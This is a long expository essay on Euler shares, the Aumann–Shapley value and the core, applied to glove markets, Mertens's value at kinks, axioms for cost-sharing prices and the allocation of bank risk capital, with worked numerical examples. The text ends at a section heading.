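Aumann and Shapley had an economic application in mind. Producers own raw materials and can each turn them into finished goods, and the members of a coalition may redistribute their materials among themselves. Suppose that every producer can make $\sqrt{m}$ units of goods from $m$ units of material. There is one unit of producers of type $A$, who have no material, and one unit of type $B$, who have 2 units of material each. A coalition with $a$ of the first type and $b$ of the second does best by spreading its $2b$ units of material evenly over $a + b$ producers, which makes

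$$f(a, b) = \sqrt{2b(a + b)}.$$

Each producer has decreasing returns to material, but $f$ has degree one because twice as many producers with twice as much material can produce twice as much. At $(1, 1)$ the total is 2, and the Euler shares are 0.5 for type $A$ and 1.5 for type $B$.

The producers could instead trade in a market. If material costs 0.5 per unit, every producer wants to use 1 unit, since a little more material would then add output at a rate of 0.5 per unit. The $A$ producers each buy 1 unit for 0.5, produce an output of 1 and keep 0.5. The $B$ producers each use 1 unit, sell the other for 0.5 and end up with 1.5. These are again the Euler shares, although the definitions of the value and the core don't involve prices.

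According to Neyman, all games that come from perfectly competitive markets satisfy superadditivity and homogeneity of degree one. Hart (2001), in *Values of Perfectly Competitive Economies*, explains that competition is perfect when each agent is too small to affect prices and so takes them as given. Hart's "Value Principle", stated in *Measure-Based Values of Market Games*, says that in such economies every allocation that gives people their values is one a competitive market could produce. The converse also holds if the economy is smooth enough. For large finite games, Wooders and Zame show that the Shapley value is nearly in the core, meaning that no coalition can gain more than a small amount by leaving.

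This improves on Wicksteed's argument in one respect. He assumed that workers and landlords bargain separately, whereas the Euler shares survive in the core even though any group may leave together. But a group that leaves takes only what it can make by itself. If all the workers leave the workshop, they make nothing, so in the core their power to ruin the owners doesn't earn them anything. In the table above, uniting raises the workers' value from 12 to 13.5 because they refuse to join anyone except as a single block. Whether the Euler shares describe an industry with a strong union therefore depends on whether the union can keep its members from making separate agreements with employers. The model also assumes that a coalition can form without cost and that those who remain outside can't interfere with what it makes.

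Having many small participants isn't enough for any of this. Suppose shareholders decide by simple majority who receives a prize of 1. As the holdings become small, each shareholder's value approaches their fraction of the votes. Neyman gives this result for all such voting games in which the required majority isn't close to none or all of the votes. A group with 51 per cent of the votes would then receive 0.51, but it could vote itself the entire prize. For every division, some majority could vote itself more, so the core is empty. The total jumps from 0 to 1 at half the votes and doesn't scale with the number of people.

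Ostroy and Song also warn that if the function has a kink, the core may contain many divisions, and even infinitely small individuals can then influence which one comes about. They object that continuum models make constant returns look like an unavoidable result of size. In these models, groups that are tiny compared with the population can already achieve the highest possible gains per head, but the division of labour can rule this out if the variety of types grows with the number of people. *Large Games and Economies with Effective Small Groups* (2015) shows that, when there are enough players of every type, small groups can achieve almost all the gains if and only if the payoff per head stays below some fixed limit.

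Suppose each newcomer brings a new skill, and $n$ people together make $n^{1.1}$. A thousand people make about 1,995. If one of them leaves, the total falls by about 2.19, so paying everyone the amount that would be lost without them would take about 2,195, which is 10 per cent more than the group makes. With a million people, each person is a thousand times smaller relative to the whole, but the payments still exceed the total by 10 per cent.

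## What are the shares where the function has a kink?

A kink can leave a market with many stable divisions, and this happens even in the simple market for gloves that Shapley studied. A left and a right glove make a pair worth 1, and an odd glove is worth nothing, so $L$ left gloves and $R$ right gloves are together worth

$$f(L, R) = \min(L, R).$$

This function has degree one. With 3 left gloves and 2 right ones, the total is 2. Slightly more left gloves would add nothing, while slightly more right gloves would add value at a rate of 1. The gradient is therefore $(0, 1)$, and the Euler shares are 0 for the left gloves and 2 for the right gloves. If five people own one glove each, this is also the only division in the core. Without any one of the left-glove owners, the other four could still make both pairs, so no left-glove owner can demand a share.

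Now suppose there are 2 gloves of each kind. An extra left glove would still add nothing, but losing one would reduce the total by 1. Left gloves therefore have no single marginal product, and neither do right gloves. Any price $a$ between 0 and 1 for a left glove, with $1 - a$ for a right glove, gives a division in the core.

### Supporting slopes

A directional derivative is the rate at which a function changes as one moves away from $x$ in a chosen direction $d$:

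$$f'(x; d) = \lim_{\varepsilon \downarrow 0} \frac{f(x + \varepsilon d) - f(x)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a smooth function, the rate for adding two components together is the sum of their separate rates. But in the glove market with equal numbers of left and right gloves, the rate is 0 for adding left gloves, 0 for adding right gloves and 1 for adding both together.

The surface $z = \min(L, R)$ looks like a roof, with two flat slopes that meet in a ridge along $L = R$. Away from the ridge there is one tangent plane, but on the ridge many planes touch the roof without cutting through it. The slopes of such a plane form a supergradient, a list $p$ that satisfies

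$$f(y) \le f(x) + p \cdot (y - x) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

On the ridge, the supergradients are the pairs $(a, 1 - a)$ with $a$ between 0 and 1, which are the stable prices.

Each supergradient of a function of degree one divides the total exactly. To see why, put $y = 2x$ in the inequality. Since $f(2x) = 2f(x)$, it becomes $f(x) \le p \cdot x$. With $y = \tfrac12 x$ it becomes $f(x) \ge p \cdot x$. Therefore

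$$p \cdot x = f(x).$$

At a kink, the rule no longer gives a unique division, but every division it gives still allocates the full total. Substituting the full-allocation equation into the definition of a supergradient leaves $f(y) \le p \cdot y$, which means that no coalition $y$ can make more on its own than it receives. Every supergradient of a concave function that is homogeneous of degree one therefore gives a division in the core.

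Pareto's example, in which each labourer must have exactly one acre, has the same form because output is proportional to the number of labourers or the number of acres, whichever is smaller. When the two numbers are equal, marginal products limit the labourer's wage to a range, and the landlord gets exactly what remains at any wage in that range.

Ostroy and Song give a test for kinks that uses only losses. They multiply each component's amount by the rate at which the total falls when a little of that component is removed, then add the results. If the sum equals the total, the function has a gradient at that point. With 3 left gloves and 2 right ones, the sum is $3 \times 0 + 2 \times 1 = 2$, which is the total. With 2 of each, the sum is 4, twice the total, so there is a kink. The test works for concave functions because the rate of loss is the highest price that any supergradient gives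 a component. The prices in every supergradient, multiplied by the amounts, add up to the total, so if the highest prices do too, there can be only one supergradient.

Ostroy and Song state the test for all functions of degree one, but it can fail for functions that are not concave. At $(1, 1, 1)$, the function $\min(x, y) + \max(y, z)$ equals 2, and the rates of loss for $x$, $y$ and $z$ are 1, 1 and 0. These rates add up to 2, but the function still has a kink there, because reducing $x$ lowers the total at a rate of 1 while increasing $x$ adds nothing.

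### A gap that replication doesn't close

The Euler gap is the sum of the contributions of one person of each type, minus the total for one person of each type. In a large population, the gap shrinks towards zero if the function is smooth. In the glove market with equal numbers, it stays at 1 at every scale. The market loses a pair whichever person leaves, so the two contributions sum to 2, while the total for one person of each type is 1. If a million people own one left glove each and another million own one right glove each, their contributions sum to two million pairs, but the market makes only one million.

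Ostroy and Song prove that for concave functions made of flat pieces, which include every function in their model, the gap stays above some fixed positive number however often the population is replicated if there is a kink at the actual proportions, and is exactly zero after enough replications if there is not. Suppose that each person of type $A$ owns 3 left gloves and each person of type $B$ owns 2 right ones. With one person of each type, losing either reduces the total by 2, so the gap is $4 - 2 = 2$. With two of each, losing an $A$ reduces the total by 1 and losing a $B$ reduces it by 2, so the gap is $3 - 2 = 1$. With three of each, there are 9 left gloves and 6 right ones, so losing an $A$ leaves the total unchanged, while losing a $B$ still reduces it by 2, and the gap is $2 - 2 = 0$.

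A persistent gap gives people bargaining power even in an enormous market. Suppose there are a million gloves of each kind, every glove sells for ½, and one person owns ten left gloves. If she burns one, left gloves become the scarce kind and their only stable price is 1, so her remaining nine bring her 9 instead of 5. An owner of a single left glove can't profit this way, but if he withdrew from the market, the other left-glove owners would gain almost half a million between them, so they could afford to pay him to withdraw. In a market with three million left gloves and two million right ones, neither tactic would affect the price.

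Ostroy and Song relate this power to honest reporting. For each tiny individual, there is a supergradient under which that individual receives their full contribution and so has no reason to misreport. But at a kink, no single supergradient does this for everyone. For example, a price of 1 for left gloves gives their owners their full contribution and leaves the owners of right gloves with nothing.

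If glove makers can choose which kind to produce, they will stop making the kind that is in surplus, since it earns nothing. This pushes the numbers of the two kinds towards equality, where the kink lies. Complementary goods may therefore end up at a kink more often than they would by chance.

### Averaging the slopes near the ridge

The Aumann–Shapley share averages a component's marginal product over scaled-down copies of the population. This average can't be computed when there are equal numbers of left and right gloves, because every scaled-down copy also has equal numbers, so the function has a kink there and the marginal product is undefined.

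In a large finite market, however, the people who have arrived by a given time rarely have exactly the same mix of owners as the whole market. If there are a million owners of each kind, the numbers present when half the people have arrived typically differ by several hundred. A newcomer with a left glove adds 1 if there are more right gloves than left, and nothing if there are fewer. Each happens about half the time, so the newcomer's average contribution is ½.

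Mertens (1988), in *The Shapley Value in the Non Differentiable Case*, extended the value to infinite populations with this idea. He takes the derivative at a small random distance from the path instead of on it, and then averages over the random displacements. For a concave function of degree one, the scale makes no difference, and the payment for a unit of component $i$ is the limit of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f_i\big(x_1(1 + \varepsilon X_1), \dots, x_n(1 + \varepsilon X_n)\big)\right]$$

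as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, where $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are random. If $f$ is smooth, the displacement has no effect in the limit, and the result is the ordinary marginal product. In the glove market, the derivative for left gloves is 1 on one side of the ridge and 0 on the other.

The distribution of the displacements is hard to choose. With two kinds of glove, any distribution that is symmetric between the two sides gives each kind half of the total. With three kinds, when a set of all three is worth 1, the answer depends on who owns the gloves. If there are a million gloves of each kind and every owner has one glove, each kind is the scarcest among those present about a third of the time, so each receives a third of the total. If instead 100 people own the first kind, with 10,000 gloves each, the number of gloves of that kind halfway through the arrivals is typically about 50,000 above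 or below its average, while the numbers of the other kinds vary by only about 500. The first kind is therefore scarcest about half the time and receives about half of the total, and the other two receive about a quarter each.

So even in very large markets, the Shapley value needn't approach a single limit. Neyman reports a theorem of Hart's that explains the difference between two kinds of glove and three. In markets of this type, a single limit can exist only if the core has a centre of symmetry, and the limit is then that centre. With two kinds, the core is a line segment whose centre is the equal split. With three, it is a triangle, which has no centre of symmetry.

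Mertens uses only what the infinite game itself specifies, which is how many gloves of each kind a coalition has. Suppose half the owners of one kind of glove live in one town and half in another. In a continuum, each half has the same structure as the whole. Symmetry then requires the random displacement, as a proportion of the group's size, to have the same distribution for each town as for both towns together. The displacement for both together is the average of the two towns' displacements, so the average of two independent draws must have the same distribution as one draw.

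The Cauchy distribution, a symmetric bell-shaped distribution with tails so heavy that it has no mean or variance, meets this requirement. The normal distribution doesn't, because averaging two draws reduces their spread by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Mertens proves that symmetry leaves essentially one way to average the slopes, which uses independent Cauchy displacements for groups with no members in common. His companion paper *Nondifferentiable TU markets* (1988) compares the smooth case to the law of large numbers, because it matters only that samples have nearly the right proportions. At a kink, the distribution of the small errors matters too, as in the central limit theorem.

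Mertens's value does not depend on how concentrated ownership is. With three kinds of glove, it gives each kind a third, even if 100 people own all the gloves of one kind. The finite Shapley value for that market is a half for one kind and a quarter for each of the other two, so Mertens's value approximates it poorly.

### What symmetry adds to the theorem

Mertens's payments always add up to the total. Near a kink, the gradient is close to one of the supergradients at the kink, and an average of supergradients is also a supergradient. His value is therefore one of the divisions in the core, and the companion paper describes it as a weighted centre of the core.

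One could select a division in many other ways, such as always favouring left gloves. Haimanko (2002), in *Payoffs in Nondifferentiable Perfectly Competitive TU Economies*, objects that arbitrary selections can discriminate between people, treat nearly identical economies very differently and be inconsistent from one economy to the next. ("TU" stands for transferable utility, meaning people can pass payoffs to each other like money.) He proves that for markets with finitely many types of people, Mertens's value is the only single-valued rule with four properties. Three are close to Shapley's axioms of efficiency, symmetry and additivity, although additivity here concerns an economy made up of two separate parts. The fourth is that the payoffs in two markets differ by no more than the markets themselves do, on a suitable measure of distance.

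Together, these properties imply that the payoffs are in the core, although the core appears in none of them. A later paper with the same title, *Payoffs in Nondifferentiable Perfectly Competitive TU Economies* (Edhan, 2012), extends the result beyond markets with finitely many types.

Haimanko's treatment of kinks where two flat pieces meet shows how symmetry does its work. For the gloves,

$$\min(L, R) = \tfrac12 (L + R) - \tfrac12 |L - R|.$$

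The first term gives each glove ½. The second is zero for the whole market and treats the two kinds alike, so by symmetry each kind's share of it is zero. The method also works when the function treats the components differently. At $(1, 1)$, the function $\min(4x + y,\, 2x + 3y)$ equals 5, and its two pieces have slopes $(4, 1)$ and $(2, 3)$. Half the difference between the pieces is $x - y$, and swapping the components changes only its sign, so the shares are the averages of the slopes, 3 and 2.

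Equal division at kinks also helps to explain a puzzle about the market with one left-glove owner, $L$, and two right-glove owners, $A$ and $B$. The Shapley value gives $L$ two-thirds of the dollar, but $L$'s Euler share is the whole dollar. *Shapley values non negatively weighted TU games* (2022) describes a rule by Casajus and Wiese that treats each player in a finite game as a type with a given population size, and whose payoffs match Mertens's value for a suitable infinite game. The finite game specifies totals only for groups of whole people, so someone has to decide what other populations can make. Casajus and Wiese use a construction due to Lovász, which here gives

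$$\min(L, A) + \min(L, B) - \min(L, A, B).$$

With one person of each type, every term is at a kink. Dividing each term equally among its members gives $L$ a payoff of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$, the Shapley value. The ordinary glove function, $\min(L, A + B)$, gives the same total for every group drawn from these three people, but it has no kink at $(1, 1, 1)$, and $L$ receives everything. The two functions differ for other populations. For example, with two people of type $L$ and one each of types $A$ and $B$, the first function gives one pair and the second gives two.

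A symmetry argument uses only the information in the function, and a real market may contain more. Suppose that a left glove costs 0.3 to make and a right glove 0.7, and that makers can switch between them. At a price of ½ each, left gloves bring a profit and right gloves a loss, so makers switch to left gloves and drive their price down. They stop switching only when the prices reach 0.3 and 0.7. Like the prices of ½ each, these form a supergradient and add up to 1, but they come from production costs, which $\min(L, R)$ leaves out.

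## Which fairness requirements single out the rule, and what do rival rules give?

Shapley and Haimanko each used the axiomatic method to defend a way of dividing a total. Each listed requirements and proved that only one rule meets them all. Every rival rule therefore breaks at least one requirement, and anyone who rejects the shares has to reject at least one too, which makes disagreements about shares more precise. But the proof doesn't show that the requirements are fair, and it covers only the problems to which they apply.

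### Telephone bills

An organisation that buys telephone service in bulk has to recover the cost from many small users. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (1978), Billera, Heath and Raanan looked for fair rates that would cover the whole cost. They treated the problem as a non-atomic game and charged each kind of use its Aumann–Shapley share, which averages marginal cost along the straight path from zero to the actual amounts. Samet and Tauman report in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (1982) that Cornell University adopted the method for its internal telephone bills.

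A caller has little reason to care about the value of a game with infinitely many players. In 1982 Billera and Heath, and independently Mirman and Tauman, justified the same prices using only costs and quantities. Mirman and Tauman's paper, *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*, also lets demand depend on price. It proves that, for a general class of cost functions, there are still prices at which customers buy the same quantities that were used to calculate those prices.

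Let $C(q)$ be the smooth cost of making the quantities $q = (q_1, \dots, q_n)$, with no fixed cost, so that $C(0) = 0$. A pricing rule gives each product a price per unit for every cost function and every list of quantities. There are five requirements:

- Cost sharing: the prices multiplied by the quantities add up to the cost, so the producer makes neither a profit nor a loss.
- Rescaling: prices don't depend on the units of measurement. A ton costs a thousand times as much as a kilogram.
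- Consistency: products that have the same effect on cost have the same price. If a factory's cost depends only on the total number of cars, then a red car and a blue car each cost what a car would cost if nobody recorded the colour.
- Additivity: if the cost is the sum of a labour cost and a materials cost, each price is the sum of the prices that these two costs would give separately.
- Positivity: if making more never reduces the cost, no price is negative.

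With one product, cost sharing is enough to make the price equal to average cost. The other requirements extend this to several products. Take the cost $q_1 + q_1 q_2$ at $(2, 3)$ again, where the Aumann–Shapley shares are 5 and 3. The term $q_1 q_2$ appears in the identity

$$(q_1 + q_2)^2 = q_1^2 + q_2^2 + 2 q_1 q_2.$$

The cost on the left depends only on the total number of units, as with the red and blue cars. Five units cost 25, so each has a price of 5, and the two products' shares are 10 and 15. The first product's share includes all of $q_1^2$, which is 4, and the second's includes all of $q_2^2$, which is 9. By additivity, the remaining 6 and 6 are the shares of $2q_1q_2$, so the shares of $q_1q_2$ are 3 and 3. Adding the first product's separate cost of 2 gives total shares of 5 and 3.

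This calculation assumes that a product with no effect on a cost is charged none of it. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, derives this from rescaling and consistency. Suppose that such a product had a price $p$, and that a third of a unit were treated as one new product and two-thirds of a unit as another. Their prices would have to be $p/3$ and $2p/3$. But products with the same effect on the cost must have the same price, and neither of these has any effect, so $p = 0$.

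Samet and Tauman's proof follows the same route. Every polynomial cost is a combination of powers of weighted sums of the quantities, and each power behaves like the cost of a single product. Polynomials can approximate any smooth cost function and its slopes arbitrarily closely, and positivity ensures that nearly identical costs lead to nearly identical prices. Haimanko describes the resulting prices as a natural extension of average-cost pricing to several products. He also extends the theorem to some cost functions with kinks, where only Mertens's way of averaging the slopes meets the requirements.

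### When average and marginal cost agree

Samet and Tauman also found that, without the cost-sharing requirement, the other four allow any price that is a weighted average of marginal cost along the straight path, with non-negative weights. Spreading the weight evenly gives the Aumann–Shapley price. Putting a weight of one on the end of the path gives the marginal cost at the actual quantities.

A stronger version of positivity rules out negative prices whenever cost doesn't fall as output rises near the actual quantities, even if it falls at smaller quantities. Prices must then be proportional to marginal cost, and they equal it if we also require that a product that always costs 1 per unit have a price of 1.

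In general, this stronger requirement conflicts with cost sharing. Suppose a firm's cost rises smoothly to 100 over the first 50 units and then stays at 100. At 80 units, the stronger requirement implies a price of zero, because cost is flat there, while cost sharing implies a price of 1.25. The two requirements don't conflict when cost is homogeneous of degree one, because the Aumann–Shapley shares are then the Euler shares, which meet both.

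The proof doesn't establish that the five requirements single out the Euler shares when a rule has to divide only costs of degree one, because it uses costs such as $(q_1 + q_2)^2$, which has degree two. The requirements don't restrict what such a rule would do with that cost, so other rules might meet them. *Marginal cost price rule for homogeneous cost functions* (2002) fills this gap by proving directly that, for smooth, convex, homogeneous costs, standard versions of the five requirements select marginal-cost prices.

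### Replacing additivity

As with the Shapley value, additivity is the hardest of these requirements to defend, since it isn't obvious why fair prices should depend on adding up accounting categories. Samet and Tauman show that two other requirements can replace it. The first is that if a producer sells two products only as a bundle of one unit of each, the bundle's price is the sum of their prices. The second is that if products are made independently, as cars and shoes are, the cost of making one has no effect on the price of the other.

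Together these requirements imply additivity. If a chair requires labour and wood, we can treat the finished labour and the prepared wood as two products made independently, each with a price based on its own cost. A chair is a bundle of one unit of each, so its price is the sum of their prices.

In *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, Young (1985) replaced additivity with a requirement about incentives. Product managers can change how their firm makes things, so under a bad rule they might gain by making production less efficient. Young required that if a product's marginal cost falls at every level of production, its price must not rise. He proved that the Aumann–Shapley rule is the only symmetric cost-sharing rule that meets this requirement. It does so because each price is an average of that product's own marginal costs. For a firm, this is a better argument than additivity because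 it gives a practical reason to want the rule.

### Five rules for one cost

Euler's function $\sqrt{q_1^2 + q_2^2}$ can again serve as the joint cost of two products. At quantities $(3, 4)$, the products cost 5 together, or 3 and 4 if made separately, so making them together saves 2. The table compares five ways of dividing the joint cost of 5.

| Rule | First product | Second product | Sum | Charge for 3 units of each | First product's share if the second is split in half |
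|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler shares | 1.80 | 3.20 | 5 | 4.20 | 1.80 |
| Shapley value | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5 | 4.25 | 1.87 |
| Removal contributions | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Proportional to stand-alone cost | 2.14 | 2.86 | 5 | 4.29 | 2.14 |
| Serial cost sharing | 2.12 | 2.88 | 5 | 4.28 | 1.42 |

Three of these rules follow production from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 4)$ and charge each product for the cost that its growth adds along the way. These charges add up to 5 whatever path production takes. The Aumann–Shapley rule, which here gives the Euler shares, uses the straight path. The Shapley value brings one product to its full amount before starting the other, and averages the charges from the two possible orders. The first product adds 3 if it comes first and $5 - 4 = 1$ if it comes second, so its average charge is 2.

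Serial cost sharing, which Hervé Moulin and Scott Shenker introduced in 1992 for people who use different amounts of the same service, increases the quantities of both products at the same rate until each reaches its final amount. At $(3, 3)$ the cost is 4.24, and each product is charged half. The quantity of the second product then increases alone from 3 to 4, and that product is charged the remaining 0.76.

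The serial rule protects small users from large ones. If the second product grew from 4 units to 40, the first would still pay 2.12, while its Euler share would fall from 1.80 to 0.22. But the serial rule has quantities grow at the same speed, which has no meaning until someone chooses the units, so it breaks the rescaling requirement. Counting the second product's 4 units as 8 half-units would change the serial shares to 2.68 and 2.32. This dependence on units doesn't matter when everyone uses the same service, but it is a serious defect for different products, such as cars and shoes.

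Under removal contributions, no product pays more than its presence adds to the cost, but here 2 of the 5 is left unpaid. The proportional rule covers the cost and gives both products the same percentage saving, but it is not additive and does not meet Young's requirement. Suppose the first product's manager starts wasting 2 per unit, which adds 6 to the cost. The total is then 11 and the stand-alone costs are 9 and 4, so the products pay 7.62 and 3.38. The second product pays 0.53 more than before although its marginal cost is unchanged at every level, and its manager could make a small improvement and still face a higher bill. Under the Euler rule, the first product would pay the full 6 extra.

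The last column of the table shows the shares if the firm splits the second product into two halves of 2 units each, for instance by recording the colour of its cars. The total cost depends only on the sum of the halves, not on each separately. The Euler prices are still 0.6 and 0.8 per unit, so the first product's share is still 1.80. The Shapley value now averages over the orders in which three products can arrive. The first product adds 3 if it arrives first, $\sqrt{13} - 2 \approx 1.61$ if it arrives after one half and 1 if it arrives last, so its share is the average, 1.87. The two halves have a combined share of 3.13, compared with 3 for the undivided product.

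If the firm kept splitting the second product, the first product's Shapley value would fall to about 1.74, below its Euler share. If the firm split both products ever more finely, that value would approach 1.80. The serial rule is even more sensitive to splitting, because each 2-unit half stops growing sooner than the undivided 4-unit product would.

Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on what the components are. A telephone bill could treat morning and afternoon calls as one service or two, and it would be odd if this choice changed the price of a call at night. But if three towns are deciding whether to share a dam, each can refuse to join, so replacing one large town with two changes the negotiations. The Shapley value reflects this change.

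The fifth column is a test of stability and gives the charge for 3 units of each product at each rule's prices. Making this bundle on its own would cost 4.24. The Shapley, proportional and serial rules charge more than that, so customers who want the bundle would do better on their own, though only by about 1 per cent or less. By the core theorem for functions of degree one, the Euler prices are the only ones that cover the cost and leave no group of customers better off on its own.

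### From costs to risk capital

The cost function in the table also describes a simple portfolio. The standard deviation of a position measures how widely its profit varies around the average. If two uncorrelated positions have standard deviations of 3 and 4, their combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. This is 2 less than the sum of the two, and the difference is the benefit of diversification. A bank that uses standard deviation as its risk measure has to decide how to divide this benefit between the positions.

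Most of the theory uses coherent risk measures, which have four properties. Combining portfolios never increases the total capital required (subadditivity), doubling a portfolio doubles its required capital (homogeneity), adding cash reduces the required capital by the same amount (translation invariance), and a portfolio that never does worse than another never needs more capital (monotonicity). The standard deviation has only the first two properties.

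In *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, Denault (2001) treated the positions as players in a game and set three requirements for dividing the capital. No group of positions should receive more capital than it would need alone ("no undercut"), positions that contribute the same amounts should receive the same capital (symmetry), and a holding of cash should reduce the capital by its own amount (riskless allocation). If only whole positions can form groups, the first requirement allows many divisions, and in the example the first position could receive anything from 1 to 3. Denault then allowed fractions of positions, so that a group could be three-quarters of one position and all of the other. He concluded that the Aumann–Shapley value is a coherent and practical way to divide the capital. For a homogeneous risk measure, it gives the Euler shares.

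Kalkbrener (2005), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Capital Allocation*, reached the same shares without using a game. Here $\rho(Y)$ is the capital that a portfolio $Y$ needs, and $\Lambda(X, Y)$ is the capital that a part $X$ receives within $Y$, with $\Lambda(Y, Y) = \rho(Y)$. His first requirement is linearity, which means that a linear combination of parts receives the same combination of the amounts they receive. The second is diversification, which means that no part receives more than it would need alone, so $\Lambda(X, Y) \le \rho(X)$. The third is a continuity condition.

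He proved that a division can meet these requirements if and only if the risk measure is subadditive and homogeneous, and that they then determine the division. It is easy to see why both properties are necessary. By the first two requirements,

$$\rho(X + Y) = \Lambda(X, X + Y) + \Lambda(Y, X + Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y),$$

which is subadditivity. Similarly, $\rho(2X) = 2\Lambda(X, 2X) \le 2\rho(X)$ and $\rho(X) = \tfrac12 \Lambda(2X, X) \le \tfrac12 \rho(2X)$, so doubling a portfolio must exactly double its capital. The same argument works for any other positive multiple.

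To see why the division is unique, consider the slightly different portfolio $Y + \varepsilon X$. The requirements give

$$\rho(Y) + \varepsilon \Lambda(X, Y) = \Lambda(Y + \varepsilon X, Y) \le \rho(Y + \varepsilon X).$$

When $\varepsilon$ is positive, $\Lambda(X, Y)$ is at most $[\rho(Y + \varepsilon X) - \rho(Y)]/\varepsilon$, and when $\varepsilon$ is negative it is at least that. If $\rho$ is smooth at $Y$, both bounds approach the rate at which capital rises when the bank adds a little of $X$, as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0. $\Lambda(X, Y)$ must therefore equal this rate, which is the Euler share. At a kink the bounds differ. In *On the solution uniqueness in portfolio optimization and risk analysis*, Grechuk, Palczewski and Palczewski (2018) note that several divisions can meet the first two requirements at a kink. They select one by averaging the gradient over a tiny ball around the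 portfolio.

The proof relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that the diversification requirement covers every conceivable portfolio, including $Y + \varepsilon X$, whether or not any manager runs it. The second is that the allocation can be written as $\Lambda(X, Y)$, which means it depends on the part and the whole but not on how the bank divides the rest. Csóka and Pintér (2014), in *On the impossibility of fair risk allocation*, call the second "a strange and strong assumption". It is a form of invariance to splitting, and it excludes the Shapley value from the start. It seems reasonable if the bank can redraw the boundaries between its desks at will, but much less so if the parts are separate companies.

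Homogeneity can also fail. Boonen, Tsanakas and Wüthrich (2016), in *Capital allocation for portfolios with non-linear risk aggregation*, point out that an insurer grows by selling more policies, not by multiplying every claim, so doubling the number of policies needn't double its capital. The Aumann–Shapley shares still add up to the total, but they may no longer be stable. In the portfolio above, suppose that the first position is a large set of independent policies, so that a fraction $w_1$ of them has variance $9w_1$ instead of $9w_1^2$. With a fraction $w_2$ of the second position, the capital is

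$$\sqrt{9 w_1 + 16 w_2^2}.$$

The total for the whole portfolio is still 5, but the Aumann–Shapley shares are now 2.47 and 2.53. The shares for all of the policies and half of the second position add up to 3.74, but that combination needs only 3.61 on its own. Boonen and colleagues recommend calculating the Euler shares as if every position simply scaled up and down. This again gives 1.8 and 3.2, and they prove that under suitable conditions this division is also stable for the real portfolio.

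### The symmetry that fails

Buch and Dorfleitner, in *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations, and the gradient allocation principle*, matched Denault's requirements with properties of the risk measure. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the Euler shares add up to the total exactly when the measure is homogeneous. For a homogeneous measure, the shares satisfy "no undercut" exactly when the measure is subadditive, and riskless allocation corresponds to translation invariance. Symmetry holds for all portfolios only if the measure is linear, in which case the capital for a portfolio is always the sum of the stand-alone amounts and there is no diversification benefit to divide.

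Denault's symmetry is Shapley's axiom applied to whole positions. With only two positions, it requires equal shares whenever their stand-alone capital is equal. Buch and Dorfleitner's proof uses a pair of positions, one of which hedges the other. For example, let capital be the standard deviation minus the average profit, and let $Y$ have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The first position is $-\tfrac12 Y$, which needs capital of 1. The second is $\tfrac32 Y + 2$, which has a standard deviation of 3 and an average of 2, so it also needs 1. Together they make $Y + 2$, which needs no capital.

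If the bank sold either position entirely, its capital would rise from 0 to 1. The two positions are therefore equally useful as wholes, and symmetry would give each a share of 0. The Euler shares are $-1$ for the first and 1 for the second, because a little more of the first reduces the capital while a little more of the second increases it. The bank could not use equal shares to decide which position to expand.

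Buch and Dorfleitner conclude that symmetry is too restrictive, because a single number for each group of positions leaves out too much of how the positions interact. This is persuasive for a bank that can resize its positions. Giving up symmetry may also change the amounts only slightly. In one of their examples, the risk measure is the average loss in the worst ninth of cases. Two independent positions that each need 1.333 on their own get 0.980 and 0.960 under the Euler rule.

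The Euler rule does keep some kinds of symmetry. By consistency, two components receive the same price if exchanging any amount of one for the same amount of the other never changes the total. Denault's version of symmetry also holds if the risk measure is a multiple of the standard deviation and every position has an average profit of zero. In that case, two positions that add the same amount of risk to every group must be equally correlated with the total, so their Euler shares are equal.

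Csóka and Pintér prove that when a firm's risk is divided among whole divisions using a coherent risk measure, no rule can always be stable, treat equivalent divisions equally and never charge a division more when its own contributions to risk have fallen. Young had shown that, when shares add up to the total, the last two requirements select the Shapley value for games in general. Csóka and Pintér prove that this also holds for games that come from dividing risk, and give an example with three divisions where the Shapley value isn't stable. The example is the same game as the market with one left glove and two right gloves. The middle division and either of the others could together save 1 without the third, but under the Shapley value they receive only $\tfrac23 + \tfrac16 = \tfrac56$.

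### Shares that depend on other people's decisions

Managers often have a more practical complaint about the Euler rule, which is that a manager's share can rise when he has changed nothing. In the portfolio with standard deviations of 3 and 4, if the second manager halves her position, the total falls from 5 to 3.61, but the first manager's share rises from 1.80 to 2.50. His position now makes up more of the total risk, so diversification reduces his share less. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007) mentions a related criticism, that the Euler rule doesn't suit large institutions that manage their risks in separate units.

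Guan, Tsanakas and Wang (2023), in *An impossibility theorem on capital allocation*, studied the requirement that a business line's share never change because another line has shrunk. If a risk measure of the firm's combined loss also determines its total capital, as it does under the Euler rule, this requirement forces each line's share to equal its stand-alone capital. This is because the line would have to keep the same share even if all the others shrank towards nothing and it became the whole firm. The stand-alone amounts must therefore always add up to the total. Guan and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, each line's capital must then be its expected loss, which leaves the firm nothing extra for a bad year.

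For subadditive measures and with a slightly stronger continuity condition, the result is the same even if a share may fall, but not rise, when another line shrinks. A firm can still protect its managers from each other's decisions by giving up the assumption that the total depends only on its combined loss. Guan and colleagues describe rules that base each line's share on how it does in scenarios where at least some lines do badly. A manager's share then stays the same when a colleague shrinks her business, but the total also depends on how the firm is divided into lines.

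## How well does the rule divide financial risk?

A bank or insurer calculates its risk capital for all its business together, because a loss at one trading desk may coincide with a gain at another. But it makes many decisions about one business at a time, and to judge whether a desk earns enough, it has to know how much of the capital the desk uses. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (Scaringi and Bianchetti, 2025) explains that this became more pressing after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators raised capital requirements and banks had to weigh each unit's profit against the capital it used. A bank can also use the shares to price loans and to see where its risk is concentrated. The shares usually exist only in the bank's internal accounts, and all of the capital remains available to cover a loss anywhere in the bank.

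### Three risk measures and their Euler shares

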